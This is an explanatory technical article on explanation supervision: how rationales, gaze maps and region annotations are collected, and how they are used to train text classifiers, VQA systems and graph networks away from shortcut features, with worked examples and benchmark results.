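# Explanation supervision for text classifiers, visual question answering and graph neural networks

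## What is explanation supervision?

Explanation supervision trains a machine-learning model on the reasons for the right answers as well as on the answers themselves. In ordinary training, the model receives labelled examples, like a film review marked "negative". With explanation supervision, at least some of the examples also come with an explanation, such as the words that make the review negative, the region of a photograph that answers a question about it, or the atoms that make a molecule toxic. A rationale is a part of the input that a person marks as the reason for its label. Other explanations are written as sentences, and some come from heuristics or other models instead of people. Explanation supervision is also called explanation regularisation or explanation-guided learning.

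The best-known use of explanation supervision is in image classification. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a grey patch to pictures of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in testing, and their network's test accuracy fell to 55%. When they penalised the network for sensitivity to the patch, accuracy returned to about 96%, its level on ordinary digits. Researchers have since applied explanation supervision to text, questions about pictures and graphs. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) lists GNES, a 2021 method, among the extensions to graphs.

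### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, so the word "Spielberg" appears more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, although the name expresses no opinion. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a classifier that adds up a weight for each word, and it gave large weights to such names. "Seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, counted more towards a negative classification than "failure".

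Developers usually test a trained model by measuring its accuracy on data they set aside before training, but this test tends to miss shortcuts. These in-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, so reviewers like Spielberg's films there too and the shortcut still produces right answers. The shortcut fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source or follow a different pattern, such as reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

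Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured how large the effect can be. They inserted actors' names into film reviews so that, in the training data, Morgan Freeman's name appeared mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. Their classifier, a small language model with all but its last layer frozen, labelled 75.9% of unaltered test reviews correctly. Accuracy rose to 87.0% when the inserted name agreed with the label and fell to 57.4% when it conflicted with it.

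Labels alone cannot rule this out. Sometimes a shortcut raises in-distribution accuracy, so training that rewards only correct labels will favour it. In other cases the shortcut and the proper evidence predict the training labels about equally well, so the data cannot distinguish a model that uses one from a model that uses the other. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this second case is common. For image, text and medical tasks, they trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models in each set scored about the same on held-out data but behaved differently when tested on other kinds of input. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that the training objective leaves OOD performance undetermined because it measures error only on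 in-distribution data.

An explanation adds information missing from the labels about which features the model should use. If a shortcut predicts the labels only as well as the intended features do, the model can give it up without losing in-distribution accuracy. If the shortcut was raising that accuracy, a model that gives it up will probably score lower on the standard test, even though it has improved.

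However, a model does not always learn a shortcut that is present in its data. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word "never" is present. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a classifier uses such cues by having a language model remove each cue while preserving the meaning, then checking whether the classifier's output changes. BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of ten suspected cues, and RoBERTa, a variant from 2019, used six. The test found no cues in use for sentiment classification. Explanation supervision presumably has little to offer a model that never learned the shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that much larger language models also rely on shortcuts, in this case accidental links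 between sentence structure and subject area.

For these reasons, a test of explanation supervision needs OOD data. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses three kinds of OOD test for text. The simplest evaluates the model on another dataset for the same task. In contrast sets, people make small changes to the meaning of real test examples, such as "big dog" to "small dog", and the model gets credit only if it labels the original and all its variants correctly. Functional tests use templated sentences to check a single ability, such as handling negation or typing errors.

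### The three kinds of model

A text classifier assigns a label from a fixed list to a piece of text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Most classifiers in this field are transformers such as BERT, in which every layer updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens. A final layer turns the result into a probability for each label. The explanation for such a model is usually a set of tokens.

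A visual question answering (VQA) system takes an image and a question, such as "What colour is the banana?", and returns an answer. It computes vectors for the question and for regions of the image, then combines them. The typical shortcut is to answer from the question alone, since "yellow" is usually right for bananas. Visual grounding means basing the answer on the image regions relevant to the question, and the explanation marks those regions.

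A graph neural network (GNN) works on nodes and the edges between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. The network computes by message passing. In each round, it combines every node's vector with the vectors of its neighbours. After three rounds, a node's vector can carry information from up to three bonds away. To classify a whole molecule, the network pools the vectors of all its atoms into one. An explanation picks out nodes, edges or a connected piece of the graph.

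### Measuring what influenced the output

Comparing a model's reasons with a person's requires an estimate of the model's reasons. An attribution provides this by giving each part of the input a score that estimates how much it influenced the output. Four attribution techniques come up repeatedly.

- **Attention weights** determine how much information each token takes from every other token in a layer of a transformer. The model computes them anyway, so reading them off is almost free. A common choice is the top layer, just before the classification.
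- **Input-times-gradient** starts from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input number changed very slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input number itself, and adding up the results for a token, gives the token's score.
- **Grad-CAM** applies to image networks. A late layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each map by its effect on the answer, adds the maps together and keeps the positive values, which gives a blurry heat map over the image.
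- **Perturbation** removes or alters part of the input, runs the model again and records the change. LIME, a well-known version, does this many times for one input and fits a simple model to the results.

Attention weights from a single layer can be hard to interpret because, by the top layer, each token's vector already contains information from the rest of the text. A high weight at the position of "dull" may therefore partly reflect other words. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by combining the weights from all the layers. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, call single-layer techniques local and those that span the layers global.

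Only some attribution techniques can be used in training. Training adjusts the model's parameters by following the gradient of a loss, a number that measures error. If the loss includes an attribution, the attribution must be differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly as the parameters change. A bare list of the five most important words is unsuitable because, as the parameters change, it stays the same and then changes abruptly.

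The technique must also be fast and use little memory, because the model keeps changing during training and every pass over the data requires new attributions. In 2017 Ross and colleagues timed LIME at 2.59 seconds per explanation on newsgroup posts, against 0.00052 seconds for a gradient. One pass over 7,000 texts would therefore take about five hours with LIME and under four seconds with gradients. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues trained with attention, attention rollout and input-times-gradient, and kept slower techniques for checking the finished models. The technique used in the training loss is called the guided attribution technique, and all others are called non-guided.

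### The training objective

The survey by Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), *Going Beyond XAI*, writes the general objective as a sum of three terms:

total loss = prediction loss + α × explanation loss + β × regularisation term

The prediction loss is usually cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The explanation loss measures how much the model's attribution differs from the given explanation. The regularisation term needs no human annotations. It rewards properties that a good explanation should have for any example, such as sparsity, which means that only a few parts of the input get high scores. The weights α and β set how much the explanation loss and the regularisation term count, and when both are zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. After training, the model needs only the input to make a prediction.

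Choosing α is difficult. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the first two terms, tries nine values between 0.001 and 10, and keeps the one that does best on validation data. But if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the model that scores best may be one that relies on the shortcut. In that case, Ross and colleagues recommend raising α until the prediction and explanation terms are roughly equal in size.

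An example review shows how the explanation loss works. Suppose the name "Nolan" happens to occur mostly in negative reviews in the training data. The review "Nolan film is dull" is negative, and a person has marked only "dull" as the reason. The table gives the attributions of two possible models for this review.

| Token | Human mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
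| film | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| is | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dull | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A common explanation loss is the mean absolute error, which averages the absolute difference between attribution and mark over all tokens. It is one of the losses that Joshi and colleagues compare. The loss is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.45 for model A and (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.15 for model B.

Now suppose both models assign the negative label a probability of 0.8. Both then have a cross-entropy of about 0.22, so the label alone doesn't distinguish them. With α at 1 and no regularisation term, the total losses are 0.67 for model A and 0.37 for model B, so training moves the parameters towards model B.

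### Other ways to use an explanation

Besides aligning attributions, explanation supervision can train a model to predict the explanation as a second output, either by marking tokens or by writing a sentence. The label and the explanation then share most of the network, but the label may not depend on the explanation. A pipeline guarantees this dependence because one model selects the rationale and a second model chooses the label from the selected text alone. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes earlier results on learning from rationales as mixed, with effects that vary by task and model.

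The remaining approach uses explanations to make or alter training data. One can cut an image down to the marked object and train on the cut-out with the same label, or remove the object and train the model to make a low-confidence prediction. Neither method needs an attribution technique.

Some recent evidence suggests that it matters whether one alters the training data or constrains the attributions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added artificial shortcuts: a coloured patch, a telltale background or a tint over the whole image. Altering the training data raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Constraining the attributions raised it by at most 1.6 points, even though it moved up to 14 points more of the attribution onto the clothing. Training on the cut-out clothing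 worked best when the shortcut lay outside the object, and much less well against the tint, which remains on the clothing after it is cut out. Without a shortcut, no method helped noticeably. The experiments used image models and planted shortcuts, so the ranking may not carry over to text or graphs.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The gap between 14 points and 1.6 reflects a distinction made throughout the field between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how closely a model's explanation agrees with a human one. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is easy to measure wherever people have marked rationales, but measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model, and the standard ones remove part of the input.

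DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, define two such tests:

comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the explanation

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with the explanation alone

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's original label when the highlighted words are deleted. A high value means that those words influenced the output. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, so a value near zero means that they are enough to produce the output. The corresponding measure for graphs is fidelity, which is the change in the output after deleting the highlighted nodes and edges or keeping only those.

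An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose that, for the four-word review, top-layer attention gives "dull" a score of 0.7, which agrees well with the human mark, and the model gives the negative label a probability of 0.90. Deleting "dull" lowers the probability only to 0.86, so comprehensiveness is 0.04. Keeping only "dull" lowers it to 0.55, so sufficiency is a poor 0.35. Deleting only "Nolan" lowers it to 0.52, which shows that the model depends on the name despite the high attention score for "dull". This can happen because lower layers have copied information about "Nolan" into the vector at the position of "dull". Ferreira and colleagues found that training can satisfy an explanation loss in much this way, with little change in what the classifier uses.

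Measurements on real models show the same split, though less starkly. In DeYoung and colleagues' 2019 experiments, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, while attention agreed better with the human rationales on five. On film reviews, agreement was 0.417 for attention and 0.280 for LIME, and comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME.

Removal tests can mislead too, because a text with missing words or a molecule with missing atoms is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. On the same film reviews, deleting words at random lowered the probability by 0.058 on average, a little under half the drop from deleting the words with the most attention.

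## What do the explanations consist of, and who supplies them?

Most explanations used in training come from people, often crowd workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets with explanations in text form and found that more than 90% relied on human annotators. Programs supply more of the explanations for pictures and graphs than for text.

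### Highlighted words and sentences

The most common task is to highlight the parts of a text that justify its label. Some annotators have to mark words that determine the label, while others mark words that are useful or relevant to it. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that dataset creators usually paraphrase their instructions to annotators instead of publishing them. In an early example, a 2007 collection of film reviews, annotators highlighted passages that supported a positive or negative rating.

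DeYoung and colleagues converted seven datasets of this kind, including the film reviews, into one format for ERASER. The table shows how much of the training text annotators highlighted and how well they agreed. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Text highlighted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 2,000 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
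| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 568,939 | 27.3% | 0.74 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 10,917 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| FEVER | Does Wikipedia support or refute a claim? | 110,190 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a text true? | 32,091 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages | 10,661 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
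| Evidence Inference | Did a clinical trial find an effect? | 9,889 | 1.3% | not measured |

These kappas probably overstate agreement slightly, because those for film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI come from comparing each annotator with a majority that includes their own vote. The FEVER kappa comes from 24 documents.

Estimates differ on how much time highlighting adds. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) reports that the annotators of the 2007 film reviews needed twice as long as for labels alone. DeYoung and colleagues cite later work on other tasks that found little extra effort. When they paid people to mark all the evidence in a document, their own costs depended heavily on the material. A film review took 5 minutes at $8.50 an hour, or about 70 cents, while a medical article took a professional 31 minutes and cost $13. At that price,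 the 1,924 articles in the Evidence Inference training set would cost about $25,000.

Hate speech is a harder case because people disagree about the labels themselves. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three workers classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority found it hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that label, on average about 5.5 of a post's 23 words. On 919 posts, all three workers chose different labels. Agreement on labels was 0.46 by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.42 for the same dataset's labels and 0.49 for its highlighted words. For HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, it reports 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for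 highlights. Two experts annotated those comments, but they chose between only two labels, so expertise may not explain the higher agreement.

Some of the HateXplain labels look wrong. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed the 597 of 1,922 test posts on which a classifier had disagreed with the label, and they judged 335 of those labels problematic. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, this result doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. A highlight that justifies a wrong label is worse than no highlight. Alternatives to HateXplain are scarce, particularly outside English. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level rationales in Hindi and Telugu and describes them as the first known in either language.

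### Explanations written in sentences

Highlights can only mark words already in the text, while a free-text explanation can add missing knowledge, for instance that a race track is not usually in someone's yard.

The largest such dataset is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), in which 6,325 crowd workers explained why the first sentence in each of about 570,000 existing pairs entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The workers saw the correct label, highlighted the essential words, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. For the pair "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and "A man is touching a truck", the worker explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

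Camburu and colleagues rejected explanations that were too short or that copied either sentence in the pair. They also had 11% of the explanations rewritten for following an empty template, such as "Just because" one sentence "doesn't mean" the other. They then graded a random sample of 1,000 by hand and found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate for entailment was 19.6%, partly because workers gave one reason where the pair needed several. People also word their explanations very differently. On a standard measure of overlapping phrases that runs from 0 to 100, a third worker's explanation scored only 22.5 against those of two others.

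Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected a smaller set, CoS-E, for multiple-choice questions. Workers saw the right answer and had to explain why it was the most appropriate. For a question about what made a drunk man hard to understand, the answer is "slurred speech" and the explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." The second version covers 10,962 questions, each explained by one worker. Automatic checks required at least four words and some highlighting, but Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations remained noisy. Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" attached to 529 different questions, almost 5% of the dataset, and suspect that a single worker was responsible.

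### Word lists, heuristics and gaze

With a word list, nobody has to annotate individual texts. A researcher writes down sentiment words that should influence a classifier, or names of groups that should not, and a program marks every occurrence regardless of context. It will therefore also mark "great" in "not great" or in a sarcastic remark.

Other heuristics reuse annotations that people made for a different purpose. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), people rated the sentiment of every phrase in thousands of snippets from film reviews. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) turned these ratings into highlights by keeping each phrase with stronger sentiment than any phrase inside it. In one snippet, this rule highlights "surprisingly sincere" and "awesome".

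Eye-tracking measures how long a reader's gaze rests on each word. It gives each word a graded score and doesn't require readers to say what mattered to them. However, people also look longer at long or unfamiliar words, whatever the text's label.

### Questions about pictures

For *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) built the VQA-HAT dataset by giving crowd workers blurred images that they could sharpen with strokes of the mouse. In the first version, workers saw only the question with the blurred image and had to answer it, but they often stopped sharpening too early. For example, a worker asked how many players were visible might sharpen two, answer "two" and miss the third. The researchers therefore tried a version that also showed the correct answer and asked workers to sharpen just enough for someone else to answer the question. Another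 version showed workers the original sharp image as well as the question and answer.

To compare the variants, a second group answered the questions from the partly sharpened images. They got 78.7% right when the first workers had seen the answer, 75.2% when the first workers had not, and 71.2% when the first workers had seen both the answer and the original image. People shown fully sharp images got 80.0% right, so the best maps preserved nearly everything a person needs to answer the questions. Few text datasets include such a direct check of their explanations.

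The dataset has 58,475 maps for training questions and 1,374 for validation questions. Maps made by different people for the same question had a rank correlation of 0.623. Part of this agreement comes from a preference for the middle of the picture. An artificial map that only favours the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps.

In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) objected that rubbing a blurred image may not reflect where people look. For their dataset, AiR-D, 20 people wore a headset with an eye-tracker. Each person read a question, viewed the image for three seconds and then answered. The 1,422 questions, on 987 images, were deliberately hard, and the relevant objects covered at most 4% of the picture. Only 77.6% of the answers were right, which made it possible to draw separate gaze maps for right and wrong answers. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues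 (2022) added 406 questions and reported that gaze was highly consistent between people.

Gaze also records where people look while they search for the evidence. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multimodal Explanations* that someone asked for the name of a restaurant may look at several other buildings first. They think deblurring has a similar flaw, because workers uncover irrelevant regions along the way. For their own dataset, VQA-X, they showed people the whole image with the question and answer, and collected written reasons. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an early report on the dataset, workers had to supply the clause that would follow "because". One reason for answering "yes" to "Can these people arrest someone?" is that they are Vancouver police.

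VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 pairs of questions and answers. Park and colleagues left out questions that a child under nine could answer, since it is hard to explain, for example, why a banana is yellow. They also collected 6,000 outlines of the image regions that justify an answer, but only for validation and test questions, so they can be used to test a model's visual grounding but were not meant for training it.

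Regions can also come from existing annotations. Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 images, averages 50 short descriptions of regions and 30 boxed objects per image. Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, matched these to questions automatically. Their program picks the region whose description shares the most nouns and verbs with the question and answer, provided it shares at least two. For the question "What are the people doing?" and the answer "Talking", it picks a region described with "men" and "talking", because "people" is listed as another name for "man". The program found regions or objects for about 700,000 of a million questions, but it cannot check whether a matched region answers the question.

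GQA, the dataset Chen and colleagues took their questions from, makes this matching more exact. Its questions were generated from scene graphs, which list the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. Each question therefore comes with a sequence of steps, such as finding the jeans, then the girl wearing them, then the bag to her left, and each step points to known boxes. When the answer is that something is absent, such as a red bottle on the table, there is no box to mark, so Chen and colleagues marked the objects that most often appear together with the missing one.

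### Graphs

Few people can explain a molecule's label. A chemist might mark the nitrogen and two oxygen atoms of a nitro group as the reason a compound damages DNA, but a crowd worker could not. Expert annotations are therefore expensive, and for many properties even experts don't know which atoms are responsible.

With synthetic graphs, the researcher knows the intended explanation exactly and can produce as many examples as needed. The researcher generates a random graph, attaches a small pattern called a motif, such as five nodes arranged like a house, and makes the label depend on the motif. A network may still learn to predict the label without recognizing the motif, because attaching it also changes the number of nodes and edges.

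Explanations can also come from data or from a model. In activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with very similar structures but very different potency, the atoms that differ can serve as the explanation. Attribution scores computed from a trained model can be used as targets for another model, but the second model will then learn the first one's mistakes.

### What does a human explanation guarantee?

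Carton and colleagues tested whether human rationales contain what a classifier needs. They used six text datasets: film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC, e-SNLI, SST and WikiAttack, which has 1,049 Wikipedia comments with highlighted personal attacks. They reversed the sufficiency score defined earlier, so that 1 means the highlighted words alone preserve the model's original probability.

With RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, sufficiency was 0.77 on e-SNLI, meaning the probability fell by an average of 0.23 when the model was given only the highlights. Sufficiency was 0.85 on MultiRC and almost the same on SST. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability after deleting the highlights, ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 across the six datasets. So the human rationales matter to the model's predictions, but much of its confidence remains without them.

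An explanation can score low on sufficiency because the annotator left out necessary words or because the model failed to use adequate ones. To support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, one annotator highlighted the release date but not the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In an e-SNLI pair, "sits" and "laying" are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but their sufficiency for the model was 0.002.

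These scores also don't track accuracy well. With only the highlighted text as input, RoBERTa's accuracy rose on MultiRC but fell on SST, although the two datasets had similar sufficiency scores. Carton and colleagues then both trained and tested RoBERTa on highlighted text. From all the accuracy results, they rated the human rationales as strong for FEVER, MultiRC and film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and WikiAttack.

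They see this as a hopeful sign for training on explanations, but that may be too optimistic for e-SNLI. Its annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence when the label was "neutral", and had to highlight words in both sentences for a contradiction. A model given only the highlights can therefore predict the label partly from their location, a clue it will not have when it has to find the evidence itself.

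A missing highlight is even harder to interpret. Most instructions require only enough evidence to justify the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that if a review contains "great" twice, highlighting one of them is a valid explanation. A model may properly use the other. In the ordinary validation reviews of DeYoung and colleagues, highlights cover 7.45% of the text, compared with 19.10% in 50 reviews where they asked for all the evidence. If those 50 reviews are typical, an explanation loss that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant would penalise the model for using more than half of the real evidence.

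It is also hard to tell after annotation whether a dataset's highlights are complete. DeYoung and colleagues count the FEVER highlights as complete, while Carton and colleagues do not. Both groups count e-SNLI as complete, but Wiegreffe and Marasović do not. Some labels depend on what a text lacks. A polite comment contains no particular words that show it is not an attack, so WikiAttack annotators marked almost nothing in such comments.

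Even a complete set of marks fits an attribution badly, because marks are usually yes or no while attributions are continuous. Gao and colleagues list this mismatch among the main difficulties of the field. Suppose a model's attributions add up to 1, as attention weights do, and a person has marked two words. Each marked word has a target score of 1, so no attribution can match both targets. The marks also don't show which word matters more.

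Mathew and colleagues average the marks of several annotators and rescale them to add up to 1. The researcher sets a temperature, which controls how much of the total goes to the words marked most often. Suppose that all three annotators of the review "Nolan film is dull" mark "dull" and one also marks "film". With the same marks, the target for "dull" is 0.44 at a temperature of 1 and 0.95 at a temperature of 0.2.

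| Setting | Form of explanation | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Highlighted words or sentences | Crowd workers, experts | Often leave out valid evidence |
| Text | Written sentences | Crowd workers | Errors, templates, very varied wording |
| Text | Word lists and other heuristics | Researchers, programs | Can ignore context |
| Text | Gaze | Readers | Also reflects word length and rarity |
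| Pictures | Deblurred regions | Crowd workers | Include exploration and a bias to the centre |
| Pictures | Gaze | Laboratory participants | Small datasets; includes the search |
| Pictures | Written reasons | Crowd workers | Do not mark a region |
| Pictures | Regions from existing annotations | Programs | Wrong matches; cannot show absence |
| Graphs | Marked atoms | Chemists | Expensive, and often unknown |
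| Graphs | Planted motifs | Graph generators | Artificial tasks |
| Graphs | Derived explanations | Data or another model | Inherit errors from their source |

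## How are highlighted words turned into a training signal for text classifiers?

Researchers have used highlighted words to build extra training examples, weight sentences and steer attention. They have also trained models to predict the highlighted words, and trained classifiers to ignore certain words. These methods differ a good deal in how much annotation and computing time they take.

### Contrast examples

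Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, introduced the use of rationales with the film reviews described above. Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which here gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A positive total means a positive review. Training looks for small weights that put each review on the correct side of zero by a fixed margin:

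y × (w · x) ≥ 1 − ξ

Here x is the vector of words in the review, w is the vector of weights, and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The slack variable ξ, which is never negative, lets a review miss the margin with a penalty.

For each highlighted passage, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review with that passage deleted. This contrast example lacks some of the evidence for the label, so it should get a less extreme score than the original. They added a constraint for every contrast example v:

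y × (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ′)

The number μ sets how far apart the two scores should be, and ξ′ is a second slack variable. Training then minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σξ + C′ Σξ′

where C and C′ set the cost of missing the two kinds of margin. Dividing the new constraint by μ gives it the same form as the ordinary one, so standard SVM software can treat the difference between a review and its copy as one more training example.

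For the review "Nolan film is dull", the contrast example is "Nolan film is". The two texts differ only in "dull", so the constraint requires "dull" to have a sufficiently negative weight. It doesn't restrict the weight of "Nolan", but that weight can still shrink because training penalizes large weights and "dull" now supplies more of the required margin.

One annotator highlighted passages in 1,800 reviews, with an average of 8.55 passages per review. Both SVMs were trained on 1,600 of these reviews and tested on 200 others. The ordinary SVM labelled 88.5% of the test reviews correctly, while the SVM with contrast examples labelled 92.2% correctly, making about a third fewer errors. When only half of the training reviews had highlights, the SVM with contrast examples was 91.7% accurate.

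### Weighting sentences

Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) were the first to train a neural text classifier with rationales, in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. A convolutional network slides filters along the text, each responding to certain patterns of a few words, and keeps each filter's strongest response. Zhang and colleagues applied the filters to each sentence separately, producing one vector per sentence, and then trained the network in two steps.

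1. The network learns to sort sentences into positive rationales, negative rationales and neutral sentences. Nearly all sentences are neutral, so the researchers sampled equal numbers from the three classes.
2. The network adds up the sentence vectors to represent the document and learns to predict the document's label. It multiplies each sentence vector by the larger of the sentence's two rationale probabilities.

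The document vector is therefore

document vector = Σ sentence vector × max(p_positive, p_negative)

A sentence of praise with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 gets a weight of 0.7, while a line of plot summary with 0.05 for each gets a weight of 0.05 and contributes very little.

On the film reviews, accuracy was 90.43%, against 87.14% for the same kind of network with an unweighted sum. A third network, which learned its sentence weights from the document labels alone, reached 86.69%. Its lower accuracy suggests that the gain came from the highlights and not merely from having sentence weights.

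The other four datasets are medical articles, labelled by whether a clinical trial guarded against a particular bias, such as by concealing from patients which treatment they received. An article has about 300 sentences, and on average fewer than one is marked. The rationale-trained network beat the network with label-only weights by 2.2 to 6.3 points. Its lead over the strongest competitor was smaller, at 0.1 to 2.2 points, but on every dataset that competitor was an SVM that also used the marked sentences.

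Zhang and colleagues also reran the contrast-example method. It reached 88.89% on the film reviews, about two points more than their best ordinary SVM. It beat the best ordinary SVM on only two of the four medical article datasets, by half a point or less.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested whether the sentence weights also make better explanations for people. They highlighted each network's three top sentences in 166 film reviews that both weighted networks had classified correctly. Mechanical Turk workers saw both versions of each review with its label and chose the one whose highlights better supported the label. They preferred the rationale-trained network for 43% of the reviews and the label-only network for 20%, and rated the two equal for 36%. In a positive review of a period drama, the label-only network picked out two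 sentences about New York society and marriage, while the rationale-trained network picked out "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

This experiment measured plausibility, since the workers could not tell which sentences had influenced the network. Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both networks got wrong. The rationale-trained network tended to highlight support for the wrong label, while the label-only network more often highlighted support for the right one, which would be more useful to a person checking the classifier's work. There were too few such reviews to be sure of this difference.

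### Supervising attention

In a transformer, the highlights can serve as targets for the attention weights. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT this way when they released HateXplain in 2020. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* introduced a more recent example, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), in November 2025.

Every layer of BERT has 12 heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. SRA supervises a single one, head 7 of layer 8, counting from zero. It takes the attention that this head gives to each token when it updates the marker at the start of the text, because the classification uses that marker's final vector. A token counts as marked if at least half of the annotators who highlighted anything in the post chose it. For a post of n tokens, the loss is

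attention loss = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

total loss = cross-entropy + 10 × attention loss

where aᵢ is the attention to token i, rescaled so that all the values add up to 1, and rᵢ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other. The attention loss applies only to posts that are labelled offensive or hateful and contain marked words. For normal posts, training uses the cross-entropy alone.

For the two models in the earlier example, the attention loss on "Nolan film is dull" would be 0.305 for model A, which relies on the name, and 0.03 for model B. Multiplied by 10, these losses are 3.05 and 0.30, while the cross-entropy is 0.22 for both models. At this setting, the attention term can easily outweigh the cross-entropy term. When a post has several marked words, the attention loss is lowest if the head divides its attention evenly among them.

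The table compares SRA on HateXplain with two earlier BERT models and with SRA's own network trained without the attention loss. Agreement is IoU F1, which counts a highlight as correct if the words it shares with a human highlight make up more than half of all the words in the two combined. The fairness scores measure how well the model ranks toxic posts above normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The first uses only posts that mention a social group. The second is low if the model wrongly flags normal posts that mention a group, and the third is low if it misses toxic posts that mention one.

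| Measure | BERT, labels only | BERT, supervised by Mathew and colleagues' method | SRA | SRA's network without attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.696 | 0.684 |
| Agreement with human marks | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.539 | 0.019 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.417 | – |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.160 | −0.013 | – |
| Fairness: posts that mention a group | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.714 | 0.717 |
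| Fairness: false alarms | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.718 | 0.717 |
| Fairness: missed attacks | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.835 | 0.817 |

SRA made the attention far more plausible but changed little else. As the weight of the attention loss increased from 0.05 to 100, agreement rose steadily from 0.397 to 0.572, while classification quality fluctuated without a clear trend. The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Comprehensiveness was slightly lower than for the unsupervised BERT model, but sufficiency was better.

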